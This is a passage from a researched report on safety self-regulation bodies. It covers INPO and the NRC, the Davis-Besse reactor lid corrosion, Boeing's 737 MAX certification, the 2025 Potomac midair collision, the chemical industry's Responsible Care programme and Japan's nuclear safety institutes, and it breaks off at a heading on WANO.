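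INPO inspected both groups of reactors, so any effect it had on both cancels out in the comparison. The study therefore can't be used to estimate the size of INPO's effect, and market reform remains a rival explanation for some of the gains after 1999. But the results do bear on the regulator behind INPO. Hausman (2014) wrote, in a summary for general readers, that her explanation relies heavily on a strong regulator that can shut unsafe plants. If an unsafe plant could keep running, its owner would lose much of the financial reason to fix it. She added that an owner who expected to close a plant soon might skip repairs.

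### Airline deaths per boarding

Airline safety has a more direct measure, the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torres calculated in 2024 that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, every 1.3 million in 1988–1997, every 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and every 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

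Flying was therefore becoming safer long before CAST existed. The risk fell by nearly three-quarters between the first of those decades and 1988–1997, and CAST began only at the end of that period. The risk then fell by more than four-fifths over the next twenty years. This faster decline is consistent with CAST having helped, but the figures are worldwide, and many of the passengers flew with airlines that had little involvement with CAST. Some of the earlier progress may also be due to the NTSB and the confidential reporting system, which had been operating since the 1970s.

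CAST also started just after the unusual run of fatal crashes in the mid-1990s. Bad luck likely contributed to that run, so the rate would probably have dropped afterwards even if nobody had done anything. Regression to the mean is a much more serious problem here than it was for the 47 nuclear plants, because fatal accidents are much rarer than unplanned outages.

Better cockpit warnings are the most obvious rival explanation. The FAA later required a more advanced version of the ground proximity alarms that followed TWA 514. The newer system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so it warns crews earlier. It prevents crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. CAST promoted it too, so the two explanations overlap. The FAA's rule probably did more to get it into every airliner, since an airline can ignore CAST but not the FAA.

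Billions of people board aircraft each year, so researchers can detect a change in the passenger death rate within about a decade. Nuclear accidents are too rare for researchers to detect a change in their rate that quickly.

### What no accident since 1979 can prove

No American power reactor has had an accident like Three Mile Island since 1979. That sounds like strong evidence of safety, and simple arithmetic shows how strong it is.

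A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The United States had 104 operating reactors in 2007 and has 94 today, and it had fewer than either at the time of the accident. An average of about 95 over the 47.5 years since then gives roughly 4,500 reactor-years, which is precise enough here.

Suppose that the chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core is *r* per reactor-year, and that accidents happen independently. The chance of none in *N* reactor-years is then about *e*^(−*rN*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of an accident-free record, which is about 3/*N*. With 4,500 reactor-years, this upper bound is 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. It would be about 1 in 1,300 if the true count were 4,000, and about 1 in 1,700 if it were 5,000.

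A rate of 1 in 1,500 would mean an accident somewhere in today's American fleet about every 16 years. Few people would consider that acceptable, yet the record since 1979 is barely enough to rule out a higher rate. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from the record.

Wallace gives about 400 reactor-years without a major event before the 1979 accident. A single accident gives only a very rough estimate of the accident rate. If we knew that the rate before 1979 was one accident per 400 reactor-years, we could be sure that something had improved, because the chance of the clean record since then at that rate would be about 1 in 77,000. The table shows how well different rates fit the two periods.

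| True rate per reactor-year | Chance of no accident in 400 reactor-years | Chance of no accident in 4,500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 37% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,500 | 77% | 5% |
| 1 in 4,500 | 91% | 37% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 98% | 80% |

A first accident after 400 reactor-years would not be very surprising if the accident rate were anywhere between about 1 in 110 and 1 in 16,000 per reactor-year. At a lower rate, an accident that early would have been very bad luck, and at a higher rate, the industry would have been very lucky to go that long without one. The range includes rates lower than 1 in 1,500, which we cannot rule out as today's rate.

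Splitting the record at the accident makes the comparison worse. INPO was created because of Three Mile Island, so any before-and-after comparison puts that accident in the earlier period. Even if an industry's accident rate stayed constant at 1 in 400 reactor-years, splitting its history just after its first accident would put one accident in the earlier period and leave a 37 percent chance of none in the next 400 reactor-years. If none occurred, the industry would seem to have eliminated accidents without having changed anything.

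A fairer test uses the whole record, one accident in about 4,900 reactor-years, to calculate how likely the accident was to come so early. If the risk had been constant, the accident would have been equally likely to fall anywhere in the record, so the chance of it falling in the first 400 reactor-years would have been about 8 percent. That is some evidence that reactors became safer, but 8 percent is above the 5 percent threshold that researchers conventionally use.

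Near misses strengthen the case that the risk before 1979 was high. A serious fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 led the NRC to revise its fire regulations, and an event very similar to the Three Mile Island accident had already happened at another plant. Safety probably did improve, and these events and the fall in unplanned outages are better evidence of that than the absence of a second meltdown.

The calculation also averages over almost half a century, so it would miss a recent decline in safety. The last ten years contain only about 950 reactor-years, which gives an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 300 per reactor-year. If inspections had become lax in that time and the risk had doubled or tripled from a low level, the accident record would most likely look the same.

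## When vigilance slipped: what inquiries and audits found

Inquiries sometimes reveal a recent decline in safety that the accident record would not show. Investigators can read internal files, question staff and establish who knew about a danger before it caused harm. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, on Boeing's 737 MAX and in the airspace over Washington, people inside the safety system had known of the danger for years.

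### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes in the reactor vessel's lid through which control rods enter. The nozzle tipped sideways, though more than six inches of surrounding steel should have held it in place. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the crack and eaten a hole of 20 to 30 square inches through the steel. At the hole, only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick had been holding in the reactor's pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

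GAO, Congress's audit agency, judged in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the reactor would have lost its cooling water if the lining had burst, and that the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had then failed. Operators at the same plant, Davis-Besse, had made the mistake in 1977 that foreshadowed Three Mile Island.

According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, American plants had reported damage from leaking boric acid for more than 30 years. In 1993 the associations of reactor owners told the NRC that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but that staff would notice the acid deposits long before the damage became dangerous. Owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors, including Davis-Besse's, estimated that the damage would take six years to become dangerous. The NRC agreed with the associations' assessment.

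Tests that imitated a leaking nozzle suggested the acid could remove about four inches of steel a year. At that rate it would get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the two years between Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdowns. Some people at the NRC knew about these results, but most of its staff did not.

The industry's argument also assumed that each plant would inspect its lid properly, and the owners' association never checked whether its members did. The task force's account of Davis-Besse shows how badly the assumption failed:

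| Year | What staff saw or proposed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Engineers proposed larger openings for inspecting and cleaning the lid | Managers cancelled the work, revived the plan in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times |
| 1996 | Rust-coloured deposits at one nozzle, with only 50 to 60 percent of the lid visible | Staff left some deposits in place and took nearly three years to close the problem report |
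| 1998 | Acid had completely dissolved one nut on a valve and 93 percent of another | The company gave some staff an hour of training on acid corrosion |
| 2000 | "Mountains" of deposits, in which the inspection camera got stuck | Workers washed the lid but left deposits near its centre, and the reactor restarted |

In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons of the valve incident at an industry workshop. One lesson was that red or brown deposits meant serious corrosion, and his last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" His colleagues had filmed red and brown deposits on the reactor lid a year earlier.

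The task force traced this failure partly to money and deadlines. Between 1991 and 2001 the plant's engineering budget fell by almost 60 percent after inflation, and its engineering staff fell from 218 to 123. During the 2000 shutdown, workers removed the cleaning equipment after one day, without consulting the engineer in charge, and reinstalled the lid on schedule. Quality auditors then praised the cleaning without looking at the lid or the videotapes.

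In 2000 the plant also disbanded the independent safety engineering group it had set up after a serious failure of its cooling equipment in 1985. It gave the group's work to the quality auditors.

### Good marks from both inspectors

An NRC inspector based at Davis-Besse learned of the deposits at the start of the 2000 shutdown but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. The regional office was short of staff and busy with plants it considered worse. It left inspection posts at Davis-Besse vacant for long periods and in 1999 spent far fewer hours there than at comparable plants.

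The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, argues in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011) that Davis-Besse's good reputation led to fewer inspections, which found few problems, which confirmed the reputation. In April 2002, a month after the hole was discovered, the NRC rated Davis-Besse among the country's best plants for the previous year. The same day, as UCS's *Rapid Regulator Response* recounts, the NRC reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island.

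INPO apparently thought well of the plant too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Davis Besse Assignment*, a 2006 teaching note by the nuclear engineering professor Andrew Kadak, calls it "an INPO 1 plant", the top rating. Outsiders can't confirm the rating. Kadak concluded that INPO did not have an effective evaluation programme. One plant is too little evidence for such a broad verdict, but this failure concerned management and safety culture, which INPO is supposed to evaluate more deeply than the NRC does. INPO and the NRC may also make the same mistake because a plant that runs smoothly impresses both.

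The NRC then had a chance to intervene. After another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles in 2001, the agency asked vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff prepared an order to close the reactor, but settled for a shutdown by 16 February. GAO found that the agency's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet still above the level the NRC normally accepted.

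The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about FirstEnergy's finances. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that report, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. In a 2006 settlement with the Justice Department, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

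### What the NRC and INPO changed

The reactor stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million and required plants to examine their reactor lids more thoroughly. NRC managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the agency's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Inspections at the other American reactors of the same general type found no comparable corrosion.

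By May 2004 the NRC had carried out fewer than half of its planned actions, and GAO warned that it was not addressing three deeper weaknesses. The NRC had no adequate way to spot early signs that a plant was declining, no specific guidance on when to shut one down, and no system for checking whether the lessons of earlier incidents had lasted. The NRC disagreed with GAO's recommendations on the first two.

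In November 2002, someone leaked to the New York Times a confidential report that INPO had written for its members. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) describes the report's warning that putting production ahead of safety could be a problem across the industry. So INPO was willing to criticise its members, but the public learned of the criticism only through the leak. INPO later published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), which names Davis-Besse and warns managers against relying on a narrow set of performance indicators, which was sound advice for inspectors as well.

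### Boeing's engineers as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the design well, but their employer loses money if they delay the project. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to the company, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

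Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS, software Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like older 737s, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the crew lost control.

The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but none told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and the FAA specialists who let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know about the change.

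The FAA had better information after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. The regulator at Davis-Besse had also allowed operations to continue despite a worrying risk estimate.

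Pilots also sent reports to ASRS. One wrote in November 2018 that the MAX flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Some described the nose dropping unexpectedly while the autopilot was on. MCAS does not operate then, so those reports probably concerned something else. Confidential reporting could hardly have exposed the danger before the first crash, because pilots had not been told MCAS existed.

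The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than most other major regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. These reforms did not fix Boeing's manufacturing problems, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The NTSB blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing, and found that the FAA's inspections had failed to deal with repeated problems in the company's records. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of Boeing's authority to certify newly built jets.

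The Boeing arrangement lacked two of the nuclear system's protections. INPO's evaluators include people from other companies, whereas Boeing's representatives judged their own employer's work. Shared fate was also weak, because Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, did not suffer with it and delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing in 2019.

### Close approaches over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

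The jet's approach path to the runway crossed a helicopter route. Helicopters on that route had to stay below 200 feet, but even one that obeyed the limit could pass about 75 feet beneath a landing aircraft. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid other traffic, including at night.

The FAA had evidence that this was dangerous. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, roughly one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Since 2011, at least one airliner a month had received a cockpit warning to climb or descend because of a helicopter.

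Aviation had therefore solved the problem it had before TWA 514, when knowledge of a near miss stayed within one airline. The FAA had access to the records but did not use them to review the route. The NTSB's probable cause, quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), lists the FAA's placement of the route first. The NTSB also blamed the agency for not regularly reviewing the routes and data and for not acting on earlier recommendations to reduce the risk. AVweb counted 48 new recommendations.

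The FAA closed the most dangerous stretch of the route within two months of the crash, after the NTSB's urgent recommendations. Wider changes have been harder to make. Since 2008 the NTSB had recommended cockpit equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require it on aircraft that fly near busy airports. In February Homendy (2026) presented the board's findings to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Later that month, after the Pentagon withdrew its support, the bill won a majority in the House but not the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. Leaders of the House transportation committee preferred their own bill, HR 7613.

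### How organisations forget

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied drug companies that swing between learning and forgetting. A serious error draws a company's attention to safety. Over time, attention returns to other goals, such as new products, and another serious error becomes more likely. Davis-Besse followed a similar course when it created its safety group after one failure and disbanded it 15 years later.

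Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied what makes airlines learn. Using American data from 1990 to 2007, they compared each airline's safety record over time with earlier accidents and near misses. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

Some of an airline's improvement after its own accident could be a return to normal luck. That is a weaker explanation for improvement after another airline's accident, so the finding that airlines learn from one another looks fairly sound.

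The result closely fits the Potomac case. All 15,214 close approaches ended safely, and they would have looked like ordinary traffic to a controller handling several a day. The acid at Davis-Besse had also sat on the lid through years of successful operation. A body that collects near misses therefore needs someone whose job is to decide which harmless-looking ones matter, and it needs the authority to act on that judgment.

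### What the NRC's critics got right

The NRC's critics had complained about slow corrections long before Davis-Besse. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who*, a mid-1990s report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not yet made. It also found that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any change. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, since a study can show that a problem is less serious than it first seemed. But POGO was right that the NRC could call an issue "resolved" before any plant had fixed it.

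The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* dates the NRC's decline to the 1990s. The NRC hired 146 inspectors after the accident and its budget rose sharply, but a Republican Congress later threatened deep cuts and the agency issued far fewer fines. Plants were also having fewer unplanned shutdowns by then, so better performance may explain some of the drop in fines, but it cannot explain the unfilled inspection posts at Davis-Besse.

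UCS examined the NRC's ratings from 2000 to 2010 and found that, in an average quarter, 23 reactors were outside the best category, spread almost evenly among the agency's four regions. UCS suspected that the number of available inspectors limited how many plants a region was willing to call troubled. Part of the evidence came from unnamed NRC staff, and a similar mix of plants in each region could also explain the pattern. However, plants' self-reported performance figures were in the best band more than 99 percent of the time, so the ratings depended almost entirely on the inspectors' findings.

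UCS also credited the NRC where it thought the system had worked. When performance declined at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, its owner blamed isolated events. The NRC kept adding inspections until the company replaced the plant's senior managers, and performance recovered.

### Do these lapses refute lasting vigilance?

The lapses refute the idea that a permanent safety body keeps a constant watch. At Davis-Besse, INPO and the NRC passed the first test of lasting vigilance, since they still existed, but failed the fourth for several years. The FAA also failed the fourth test in both of its cases.

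These findings are weaker evidence of a general decline. The lid at Davis-Besse was an extreme case among 69 reactors of its type, and inquiries are set up to examine failures. Some weak plants also recovered. One reactor at LaSalle, one of the two Commonwealth Edison stations that were idle in 1997, stayed in the NRC's best category throughout the next decade's ratings. That is only moderate evidence of recovery, because the same rating system had put Davis-Besse near the top.

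The NRC had demanded the inspections that led to the discovery of the hole at Davis-Besse because of cracks at another plant, so the system caught the problem before anyone was hurt, though very late and partly by luck. The dangers of the MAX and the Washington helicopter route became widely known only after people died. In all three cases, independent investigators then criticised the regulator in public. INPO cannot easily do the same, because it has promised its members confidentiality.

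Permanent institutions sped up the response. The NTSB could issue urgent recommendations six weeks after the Washington collision because its investigators were already in place. These bodies seem to correct themselves after a visible failure but to be much less reliable at noticing slow drift. Correction also depends on outsiders with access to the files and enough independence to publish what they find.

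### INPO and the reactor start-ups in 2026

INPO may never get to inspect some of the new reactors. The Energy Department's pilot programme aimed to have advanced reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. In April, only one of the nine participating companies belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, and E&E News asked them all about their plans. Oklo said it hoped to join as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open without committing. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy did not say whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

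The reasons were partly practical. Aalo was waiting for the NRC's rules and was unsure how well INPO's model would fit smaller reactors. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, said that start-ups question any expense that does not directly help them make money, and that newcomers who have not seen INPO improve a plant's reliability are more likely to regard it as red tape.

Jeff Place of INPO replied that the supplier programme already had 11 members, including Westinghouse and GE Vernova Hitachi, and that INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. He said these were most of the leading companies in new nuclear power, and that some of the few INPO had not spoken to were in the federal pilot. INPO has invited newcomers to join an advisory committee that can influence how it works with them. Place also warned that the whole industry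 could be at risk if the newcomers stayed apart, which is the shared-fate argument.

TerraPower became a full member in July, but it was already in the supplier programme in April and is not one of the nine pilot companies, so its decision is weak evidence about theirs. Membership matters more than the supplier programme because only an operator can have its running plant evaluated.

Meanwhile the NRC, at the White House's direction, was moving resources from oversight to licensing, and it planned to cut inspections, relying on the industry's safety culture. Sending fewer inspectors to good plants can be reasonable, since their time is limited. But the NRC had also trusted Davis-Besse's reputation when it cut back its visits there.

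The plan would be safer if the NRC kept some unannounced inspections at randomly chosen, highly rated plants and compared the results with INPO's ratings. Otherwise, the NRC would be relying on the industry's vigilance while giving up one of its best ways to tell whether that vigilance had slipped.

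## Similar bodies in other industries and countries

Similar bodies that did less well than INPO can help test the explanations of its success. Four useful examples are the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the Japanese nuclear industry's own institute, the Center for Offshore Safety (which the American oil industry set up after the Deepwater Horizon spill), and WANO. All four go back to an accident, and their industries all had some degree of shared fate. Researchers have far better data on chemicals than on the other three.

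### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent, according to King and Lenox's 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Polls also found that people did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

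The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), responded with Responsible Care, a programme that its members ratified in October 1989 and that every member had to adopt. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to a Canadian case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures for companies to have but not results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, asked for continuing reductions in waste without saying how large, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which nobody outside the company checked. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove,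 but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to comply, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

### Reputation as a commons

King and Lenox argued that the chemical companies were protecting a "reputational" commons, an idea they later developed with Michael Barnett. A commons is a resource that many people use and any of them can damage, such as a fishing ground. If the public cannot tell chemical companies apart, the industry's reputation is a commons. One careless company damages the reputation of all of them, and a careful company gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

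This is a version of shared fate, and it gives companies a reason to regulate one another but also a reason to cheat. Lenox (2004) lists three problems in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Some companies will free ride, enjoying the better reputation without contributing to it. Poor performers will join to hide among good ones, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also make less effort because outsiders can't see what they do, which is moral hazard.

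A trade association can also repair its industry's reputation through publicity, even if emissions stay the same, whereas fishermen cannot restore a depleted stock that way. The theory therefore explains why safety bodies form better than it explains whether they improve safety. The history fits its account of why they form. Li and colleagues cite research by Barnett and King which found that the Bhopal accident had raised the risk of sanctions against the whole industry before Responsible Care existed. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

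### What King and Lenox measured

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care changed its members' behaviour. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories have had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the plants.

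Adding up pounds of chemicals would treat arsenic like alcohol, so they weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. One pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant with others of its size that made similar products:

*R* = *E* − *Ê*, where *Ê* = *a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*s*²

Here *E* is the plant's weighted emissions, *s* is its size in employees, and *Ê* is the amount to expect from a plant of that size. King and Lenox estimated *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ separately for each branch of the industry in each year. A positive *R* means that the plant was dirtier than its peers. They averaged *R* over each company's plants, measured improvement as the fall in *R* from one year to the next, and related it to membership:

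Improvement = *xβ* + *δM* + *ε*

*M* is 1 for members of Responsible Care and 0 for other companies. *x* stands for other influences, including how dirty the company already was, its size and how well known it was. The researchers measured how well known companies were by asking business students which company names and brands they recognised. If the programme worked as intended, *δ* should have been positive.

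Members improved more slowly than comparable non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. When King and Lenox instead gave each company its own baseline, an approach called fixed effects, the difference was no longer significant. This approach estimates the effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not sped up members' progress.

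They also found signs of adverse selection. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. So were large, well-known companies, as one would expect if they had the most reputation to lose.

Members kept improving, though more slowly than non-members. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. One possible reason is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

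### More pollution, fewer accidents

In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger doubted that King and Lenox's methods could settle the question. They pointed out that companies choose whether to join. If those that expect trouble cutting pollution are the most likely to join, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted the output figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output had dropped by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

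Gamper-Rabindran and Finger solved this by using the characteristics of a company's other plants, which should affect whether the company joined but not how much a particular plant polluted. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The weak point is the assumption that the Louisiana plant learns nothing from the New Jersey clean-up, because the programme was partly meant to spread good practice. They ran statistical checks on this assumption.

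The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants whose owners did not. Across all the plants, pollution fell by an average of 4 percent a year, so the difference equals about four years of average improvement. The working paper found a smaller increase, and only in some versions of its model, so the exact figure is less reliable than the finding that membership did not reduce pollution.

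For accidents, by contrast, both available estimates favour the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used data for the same years and found that participation cut accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66.

Responsible Care may have worked better on accidents than on emissions because a company bears much of the damage from an accident itself. An explosion wrecks its plant, injures its staff and gets into the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, Responsible Care helped where members already had a strong private reason to improve, but failed where improving went against their own interest. The effect on accidents may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between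 members and non-members for 1995 to 2010. Members may have relaxed their efforts, or the other companies may have caught up.

### Adding outside auditors

Responsible Care is also a rare case in this field of a body that changed one of its rules while comparable companies outside it carried on as before. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 plants belonging to members and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but these did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

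In June 2002 the association voted to require independent certification. Members had to start certification in 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. The industry was already citing its reforms in reply to critics. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it answered Lenox's research by pointing to a modernised management system and a new security programme with outside verification.

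*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants, some belonging to members and some not, before and after the change to third-party certification. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The accident result is weaker evidence because serious accidents are rare. An earlier draft of that study, with more plants, covered only 150 accidents over 16 years, too few to detect a modest improvement.

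The auditors certified management systems, so a company could pass without meeting any particular emissions target. The association still had no record of expelling any member. Outside checks probably matter more when a bad result has consequences for the company, as a poor INPO evaluation does when the insurer sees it.

Certified companies may also have received less government attention. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. The NRC similarly plans to inspect less because the nuclear industry polices itself.

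The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports 24 percent fewer of the most serious process accidents since 2017 and more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. Members supplied these figures, which include no comparison with non-members. Chemycal, a regulatory news service, reports that members are three times safer than other chemical companies, but that ratio does not account for differences in plant size or type.

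The same association lobbies for the industry. Charlotte Bertrand, one of its officials, told Congress that members had shown their commitment to health and safety through Responsible Care for more than 37 years. Using the programme as evidence in this way makes it awkward to run strictly, because expelling a member or publishing a bad audit would weaken the association's case.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

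Japan had an industry-run safety body for nuclear power before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. After workers accidentally set off a nuclear chain reaction at a fuel plant in Tokai in 1999, power companies and their suppliers formed a network to carry out peer reviews and exchange safety information. According to World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation*, this network became part of the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI) in 2005. JANTI, which had 123 member companies, also analysed reports of operating events, so its official role covered much of what INPO does.

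Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had received research on tsunamis but not dealt with it properly. In November 2012 the industry replaced JANTI with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI). Makoto Yagi, the head of the utilities' federation, spoke of "insufficient efforts in the past".

The measures that Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (2013) set out to make the new body more effective suggest several powers that JANTI had lacked, though the industry did not publish a list of them. Only JANSI's chairman can approve its technical evaluations, which implies that operators might otherwise influence them. All the operators' chief executives meet about four times a year, and the chairman gives them recommendations in front of one another and asks for commitments. Teams spend about two weeks at a plant and return two years later to check on progress, and a senior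 representative follows each plant between visits.

JANSI's planned method was close to INPO's, including the peer pressure on chief executives. In April 2013, JANSI had about 140 staff for some 50 reactors, a ratio not far below INPO's in 2007. But the plans mentioned no penalty for a company that ignored the recommendations, and no insurer that would read the reviews.

Before the accident, the bigger difference from the United States was that Japan's nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion of a ten-year review of the accident, Suzuki (2026) quotes a parliamentary commission that called the relationship between regulator and industry "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'", meaning that the industry had come to control its own supervisor. The utilities' federation had lobbied heavily and,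 the commission found, had helped to weaken the revised guidelines on earthquakes and distort discussion of rules on severe accidents. A Japanese utility that ignored JANTI had much less to fear from its regulator than Philadelphia Electric, which ignored INPO for years until the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, founded in 2012, has its own weaknesses. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that, five years after the Fukushima accident, on-site inspections averaged 168 hours a year at each Japanese plant, compared with 2,000 in the United States. Japan's 150 inspectors received a two-week basic course, while American inspectors trained for two years. An international review had called Japan's inspection system inadequate in 2008, and Japan had largely ignored it.

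Suzuki argues that the authority has become isolated in its effort to be independent. He compares its strict requirements to homework and says operators who have completed them see no reason to do more. He fears a new version of the old belief that Japanese plants were safe. The Kemeny Commission made a similar complaint about American rules in 1979. Suzuki relies partly on interviews with TEPCO executives, who have an interest in a more accommodating regulator. Shunichi Tanaka, the authority's first chairman, defended holding all discussions in public, arguing that the public would see if operators said anything odd. He had a strong case, given how the old regulator behaved in private.

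Japan's experience also suggests that shared fate is not enough. By May 2012 every reactor was out of service, so the utilities' fates could hardly have been more closely linked. But before the accident they had treated the danger mainly as one of public confidence. Suzuki quotes an earlier inquiry's argument that pursuing people's "small peace of mind" had deprived the nation of its "great safety". The theory of the reputation commons would predict this when protecting an industry's good name is cheaper than building a higher sea wall.

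### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

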